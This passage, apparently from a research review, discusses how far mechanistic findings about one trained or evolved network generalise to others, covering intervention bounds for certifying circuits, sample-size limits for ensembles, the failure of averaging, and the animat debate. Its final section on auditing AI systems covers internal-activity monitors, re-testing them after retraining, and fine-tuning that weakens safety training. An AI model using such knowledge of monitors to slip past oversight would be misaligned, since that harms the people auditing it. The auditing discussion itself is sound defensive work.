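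The models' heads are also in similar layers, which circuit size doesn't capture. Counting layers from 0 to 11, four of the five seed models have one head in layer 8 and one in layer 10. The fifth has one each in layers 8 and 9. GPT-2 small has two heads in layer 8 and one in layer 7. Trott describes the positional correspondence among the five seeds as quite good, even where their circuit sizes differ. But this comparison covers only the heads that deliver the answer at the last token, and the models could still differ in how they compute it earlier in the sentence.

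### How many interventions does a claim need?

Nobody can list every possible prompt, so a claim about a circuit has to rest on a sample of interventions. He and colleagues proved a lower limit on how large the sample must be. Suppose an experimenter wants to certify that some pair of heads has a success rate above the threshold $\tau$, and accepts a probability of at most $\alpha$ of certifying a false claim. A procedure that is sure to certify the claim when it is true needs, on average, at least

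$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

interventions. $D$ measures how much one intervention reveals, on average, about the difference between the actual network and the most similar one for which the claim is false. If the best pair's true success rate is $\mu$, then

$$D = \mu \ln\frac{\mu}{\tau} + (1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-\tau}$$

For seed 81, $\mu$ is 0.975. With a threshold $\tau$ of 0.9 and an error probability of 5 percent, $D$ is about 0.043 and certification takes at least about 70 interventions. For seed 343, $\mu$ is 0.905, $D$ is about 0.00014, and the minimum is roughly 20,000. The same claim is true of both models, but the minimum for certifying it is about 300 times as high for seed 343. He and colleagues' procedure typically needed 391 interventions for seed 81 and about 73,000 for seed 343. Near the threshold, halving the gap between $\mu$ and $\tau$ roughly quadruples the number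 of interventions needed.

If an experiment can't distinguish the network from one for which the claim is false, $D$ is zero and no number of trials is enough. This happens, for example, when an experimenter sees only the outputs of Bohm and colleagues' two memory networks.

Showing that no smaller circuit exists usually takes many more interventions, because the experimenter has to rule out every smaller set. He and colleagues also tested larger language models, up to 7.6 billion parameters. In the models where they checked every pair of heads, ruling out all the pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions, compared with about 1,000 for all the single heads.

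Researchers often skip certification and estimate success rates from a batch of prompts. He et al. tried this on claims that were false by half a percentage point. The estimates supported the false claim 38 percent of the time with 100 prompts, and still 16 percent of the time with 2,000. A study that measured circuit sizes this way could report a difference between two seeds that came only from its choice of prompts.

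## What can the analysis of one network tell us about the others?

Researchers can establish how one network works by intervening on it enough times, but they still won't know how many other runs produced the same mechanism, because they haven't analyzed the networks from those runs.

### Four kinds of claim

An analysis might support any of four claims about the networks that solve a task:

| Claim | Can one network settle it? |
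|---|---|
| A mechanism is possible | Yes |
| A feature is not necessary | Yes, if the network succeeds without it |
| A mechanism is typical | No |
| A mechanism is universal | Only if the claim is false |

Around 1950, Grey Walter built small wheeled robots called tortoises, each with two artificial neurons. Most scientists then thought that complex behavior needed large numbers of neurons, but the tortoises' surprisingly intricate movements cast doubt on this. In *Never Mind the Iguana, What About the Tortoise?*, Husbands uses them as an example of a model that serves as an existence proof. The argument does not depend on whether other two-neuron robots would have worked in the same way.

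If a network performs the task without some feature, the feature isn't necessary, but this conclusion is only as reliable as the test for the feature's absence. The agent that Merritt and colleagues analyzed in detail has a limit cycle, so it can't show that agents can do without one, even though the cycle seems to do little. Any of the 18 robust networks without a cycle can show this. Fitzpatrick concluded from his one agent that representations aren't necessary either, but their absence is harder to establish. He tried several ways of reducing the neurons' joint activity to a few dimensions and found no candidate for a representation, but another method might have found one.

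These claims also depend on the agent's body and surroundings. Bullock's *In Defense of the Abstracted Animat* points out that an agent might need memory to search an area for food, but might not if it had live satellite photographs of the area.

A mathematical argument can sometimes prove that a mechanism is universal, which no sample of networks can do. For example, the earlier argument that a network without a loop can't keep up a walking rhythm applies to every such network, including those nobody has evolved.

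### How many networks are enough?

Suppose a fraction $p$ of all the successful networks that a procedure produces lack some feature. If we pick $n$ of them at random, the chance that all $n$ have the feature is $(1-p)^n$. When this chance is below 5 percent, a sample without exceptions would be surprising, so we can reject that value of $p$. The highest value we can't reject is the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of exceptions:

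$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Networks analyzed, all sharing the feature | Exceptions could still be as common as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 26 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Analyzing one network tells us almost nothing about which mechanism is typical. On harder tasks, it takes more runs to get enough networks to compare, because fewer runs succeed. Izquierdo got 22 successful counting agents from 300 runs with three landmarks, but only 7 from 400 runs with four and 3 from 500 runs with five. Even if all three of the five-landmark agents counted in the same way, up to 63 percent of successful agents could count differently, at 95 percent confidence.

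The 26 perceptual-crossing networks are a case where the networks differ. Eight of them, or 31 percent, have a limit cycle. The Wilson method, a standard formula for small samples, gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 17 to 50 percent for the true rate. If we draw two of the 26 at random, the chance that they agree, because both have a cycle or both lack one, is

$$\frac{8}{26}\cdot\frac{7}{25} + \frac{18}{26}\cdot\frac{17}{25} \approx 0.56$$

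A researcher who analyzed one network and assumed the next would match it in having or lacking a cycle would be right 56 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for one who always guessed "no cycle." Analyzing a few more networks might not reveal the variety either. Three networks drawn at random would all lack a cycle 31 percent of the time, and it takes seven to bring that chance below 5 percent.

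These calculations assume that the runs are independent, that the test for the feature is error-free, and that the researcher picked the analyzed networks at random. They also apply only to new networks made by the same procedure. The 26 networks come in three sizes, so the 31 percent rate depends partly on how many of each size succeeded. The rate is 4 in 10 for three-neuron networks (interval 17 to 69 percent) and 2 in 13 for four-neuron networks (interval 4 to 42 percent).

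The researcher must also choose the feature before looking at the networks. Suppose someone checks ten networks for 100 unrelated features, each of which occurs in 70 percent of all successful networks. About three of these features will appear in all ten networks by chance. For each of those, the formula would give an upper limit of 26 percent for the rate of exceptions, but the true rate is 30 percent.

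Researchers rarely choose which network to analyze at random. Merritt and colleagues analyzed their best three-neuron agent, which their scoring made very likely to be a perpetual crosser. Among the robust three-neuron networks, two of the three perpetual crossers have a limit cycle, compared with two of the seven minimal crossers. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that choosing the best agent made the analyzed network more likely to have a limit cycle.

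Choosing the easiest network to analyze could cause a similar bias. If researchers abandon the networks they can't explain, published mechanisms will look tidier than the ones evolution usually produces.

### Why averaging doesn't help

An average over many networks may be no safer a guide than a single example. In *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) tested averaging on 2,000 simulated nerve cells. They randomly set the maximum values of each cell's five conductances, which determine how easily different ions cross its membrane. In 164 of the cells, every burst of activity contained exactly one spike.

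A cell built with the average conductances of these 164 cells fired three spikes per burst. Of 500 cells sampled from within one standard deviation of the average, only 28 percent fired a single spike.

The reason is that a second spike requires a sodium conductance high enough to start it and one of the potassium conductances to be high enough to reset the cell after the first spike. A cell fires only once if either conductance is low. On a graph of one conductance against the other, the one-spike cells form an L, and their average lies outside it.

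For example, two of the cells described by Golowasch and colleagues each fire one spike per burst. One has a sodium conductance of 400 mS/cm² and a potassium conductance of 20 mS/cm², and the other has 50 and 100. The midpoint is 225 and 60. A third cell has nearly these values, 229 and 60.2, but fires more than one spike per burst, although its other three conductances are also different.

Averaging sometimes works. Averaging all the cells that fired the same, larger number of spikes produced a cell that also fired that number. But means and standard deviations don't show whether averaging will work. Graphs of each conductance on its own didn't show this either, because the one-spike cells didn't form two separate groups on either graph. To see the L shape, a researcher has to measure both conductances in the same cell.

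Averaging the weights of evolved networks is even riskier, because of the symmetries described earlier. In the example where a signal passes through two weights whose product must be 1, the pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are both perfect solutions, but their average, (0, 0), passes on no signal.

Average activity can also be misleading. Marder (2023), in *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems*, gives the example of a brain-scanning study whose average shows two active areas, even though some people use only one and the rest use only the other. An average over networks that solve a task in two ways could suggest a mechanism that none of them has.

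### The argument over invented animals

Beer described his analysis of the circle-catching agent as "a form of mental calisthenics", a warm-up for analyzing a wider range of agents. One agent is enough if the purpose is to learn how to do such an analysis. Beer never claimed that the agent was typical, and Husbands quotes him as explaining that he did not intend it as a serious model of how animals categorize objects.

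In 1978 the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested inventing a whole creature, such as "a Martian three-wheeled iguana", so that researchers could look for general principles without getting caught up in the peculiarities of real animals such as turtles. Fitzpatrick saw Beer's work as an example of this approach, but noted that adaptive behavior might not have strong general principles because it depends so much on a particular body and environment.

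The biologist and roboticist Barbara Webb objected to the approach in a 2009 article, *Animals versus Animats*. An animat is a simulated or robotic animal. Webb argued that animats can matter to biology only if their builders eventually make some claim about the mechanisms of real animals, and that inventing an animal can be a convenient way to put off testing. She asked why Beer hadn't used a very simple model of a real animal instead. In 2001, she had argued that researchers can't assume generality, although it might emerge from studying specific cases.

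Several respondents accepted much of this but thought it went too far. Husbands answered that physicists also use toy models because they are easier to work with, and that simplifying a real animal would have distracted from Beer's warm-up. He added that later researchers had built similar models of specific experiments, including the human version of perceptual crossing. Seth (2009), in *Don't throw the baby iguana out with the bathwater*, agreed that modeling particular animals is valuable but thought models could be relevant to biology in other ways. Noble and de Pinedo, in *Iguana modelling is not the only game in town*, agreed with Webb that building animats is a form of modeling, whatever its practitioners call it.

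Bullock gave the example of the Hawk–Dove game, a mathematical model of animals that either fight over a resource or back down. It represents no particular species, yet it explains why aggressive individuals can invade a peaceful population. This is a good answer to the demand that a model represent a specific animal, but it doesn't help much with a single evolved agent. The game's result follows from what animals gain and lose by fighting, so it applies wherever those gains and losses hold. An analysis of one evolved network usually includes no such derivation, and the next run may produce a network with a different mechanism.

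Another reply, *Some virtues of modeling with both hands*, was closer to Webb's position. If several mechanisms can produce the same behavior, a model judged only by its behavior may not share the animal's mechanism. Repeated runs support this worry, because even agents with the same body and task can differ inside. Fully answering Webb requires measurements from inside the animal, because however many agents researchers analyze, every network in the ensemble might differ from the animal.

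### From one network to many

Izquierdo argues for analyzing an ensemble of successful counting agents instead of only the best one. Honeybees can find food by counting landmarks, and researchers have proposed that they do this by adding one to a running tally at each landmark. Some earlier models of counting used circuits built by hand to carry out a particular strategy, so they could show only that the strategy was possible. Evolved agents may use strategies that nobody thought of. Izquierdo suggests checking whether each successful agent keeps a tally, and looking for other strategies among those that don't.

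In a related argument, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that most studies of circuits in language models use a single model, and often a single checkpoint (a copy saved at one moment in training). We usually don't know whether a circuit in GPT-2 small also exists in a larger model, in a model trained from another seed, or earlier in training. They want researchers to explain why training produces a mechanism, because that explanation could apply to every model created by the same process.

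They also ask researchers to describe mechanisms at a level of abstraction that holds across models. One study they discuss found that the general mechanism stayed the same over training and across model sizes, while the individual components involved kept changing. A claim about what one particular neuron does would then apply only to that model. But they acknowledge that in some settings even the general mechanism varies.

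Studying how a network trains can correct mistakes people make when they study only the finished network. Some neurons in image classifiers respond only to a single category, and researchers once hoped that these neurons would explain how the networks work. Biderman and colleagues describe later research which found that such neurons hurt performance and were left over from early training.

Checkpoints from one run can't replace runs from different seeds, however, because they share the same starting weights and history. Ten checkpoints from one run therefore count as one network for the bound above. Researchers can use checkpoints to see when a mechanism forms and what it replaced, but they need more runs to learn how often it forms.

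Biderman and colleagues also answer the objection that developers under pressure to release models can't wait for a theory of training. They agree that quick fixes are often necessary, and expect a science of training to supplement them.

### How to analyze an ensemble

A full analysis could go as follows, with the costs taken mostly from the perceptual-crossing study:

1. Fix the task, the network size, the score that counts as success and the feature to look for.
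2. Run the search with many seeds, and record the failures too. Merritt and colleagues simulated about 6.7 billion trials over 300 runs to get 26 robust networks. At that rate, 100 robust networks would take about 1,150 runs.
3. Retest every network under stricter conditions. With 36,000 starting positions each, 300 networks need 10.8 million longer trials. Even with finer time steps, this takes less than 2 percent as many simulation steps as evolution did.
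4. Map each network's attractors across the range of sensor values. Unlike weights, these don't depend on how the neurons are numbered or signed.
5. Trace each network's activity during the task, then disturb the parts that seem to matter and check that behavior changes as expected.
6. Sort the networks into groups, and report each group's share with its interval.
7. Pick networks at random from every group for a complete analysis.
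8. Test the conclusions on networks from new seeds.

Merritt and colleagues looked for limit cycles in all 26 networks but traced the activity of only one during the task. Tracing takes a lot of human time, so an automatic way to sort the networks, like the graphs that Turner and colleagues used, is useful. Comparing every pair of networks also takes much more work as the number of networks grows, since 26 networks form 325 pairs and 100 networks form 4,950.

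A large ensemble also makes it easier to find rare mechanisms. If a mechanism occurs in 10 percent of successful runs, a sample of five networks has a 41 percent chance of including it, while a sample of 26 has a 94 percent chance.

The stricter tests should include conditions that make the networks fail. Marder describes experiments on the circuit that produces the pyloric rhythm in crabs. The rhythm keeps its normal pattern as the temperature rises from 7 to 23 degrees Celsius, although the conductances of the neurons differ from animal to animal. At higher temperatures, the rhythm breaks down differently in each animal. A researcher who recorded only at normal temperatures would miss these differences.

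### Auditing AI systems

An audit of an AI system examines a particular model, often before release. Studying one network is enough for this purpose, because the audit's claims are only about that network. If the developer then trains a replacement and wants to rely on the old findings, one network may be too small a sample, since the replacement may use different internal mechanisms.

| Finding about the old model | What to do after retraining | What could reduce the work |
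|---|---|---|
| A certain neuron, head or direction carries some information | Find it again | A reliable way to match components between models |
| A monitor that reads internal activity works | Test it on the new model | A way to translate the new model's activity into the old model's coordinates |
| A search found no mechanism for some unwanted behavior | Repeat the search | Proof that the architecture can't support one |
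| The model behaves well on unusual inputs | Repeat the tests | Evidence that both models use the same mechanism on those inputs |
| The architecture makes some computation impossible | Check that the architecture and the proof's other assumptions still hold | The proof itself |

In McCann's small language models, a tool trained on one model worked well on another after a single rotation of the activity. An auditor might therefore be able to adapt an existing monitor instead of building a new one, but would have to fit the rotation to the new model and then check that the monitor still catches what it should.

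Consistency across small models can't justify skipping the check. If a developer retrained a small model ten times and found the same safe mechanism each time, the mechanism could still be missing from up to 26 percent of such models. Lowering that bound to 1 percent would take 299 models without an exception. The bound would apply only to small models, and nobody is likely to train hundreds of copies of a very large one.

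Earlier findings can still help an auditor decide where to look first. As He and colleagues found, certifying one expected circuit can take far fewer interventions than ruling out all the others. An auditor who knows which kind of circuit to expect, and roughly in which layers, can test that hypothesis early and search more broadly only if it fails.

The auditor's tools can also vary. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting weights can learn different features. Two audits of the same model could therefore list different features, so an auditor should retrain the autoencoder a few times before concluding that two models differ.

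Updating a model from its existing weights probably preserves more of its structure than training from scratch, but safety findings about the old model can still go out of date. Biderman and colleagues cite research in which further training on harmless data weakened a model's safety training. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. After even a small update, a developer should at least retest the safeguards that the system depends on.
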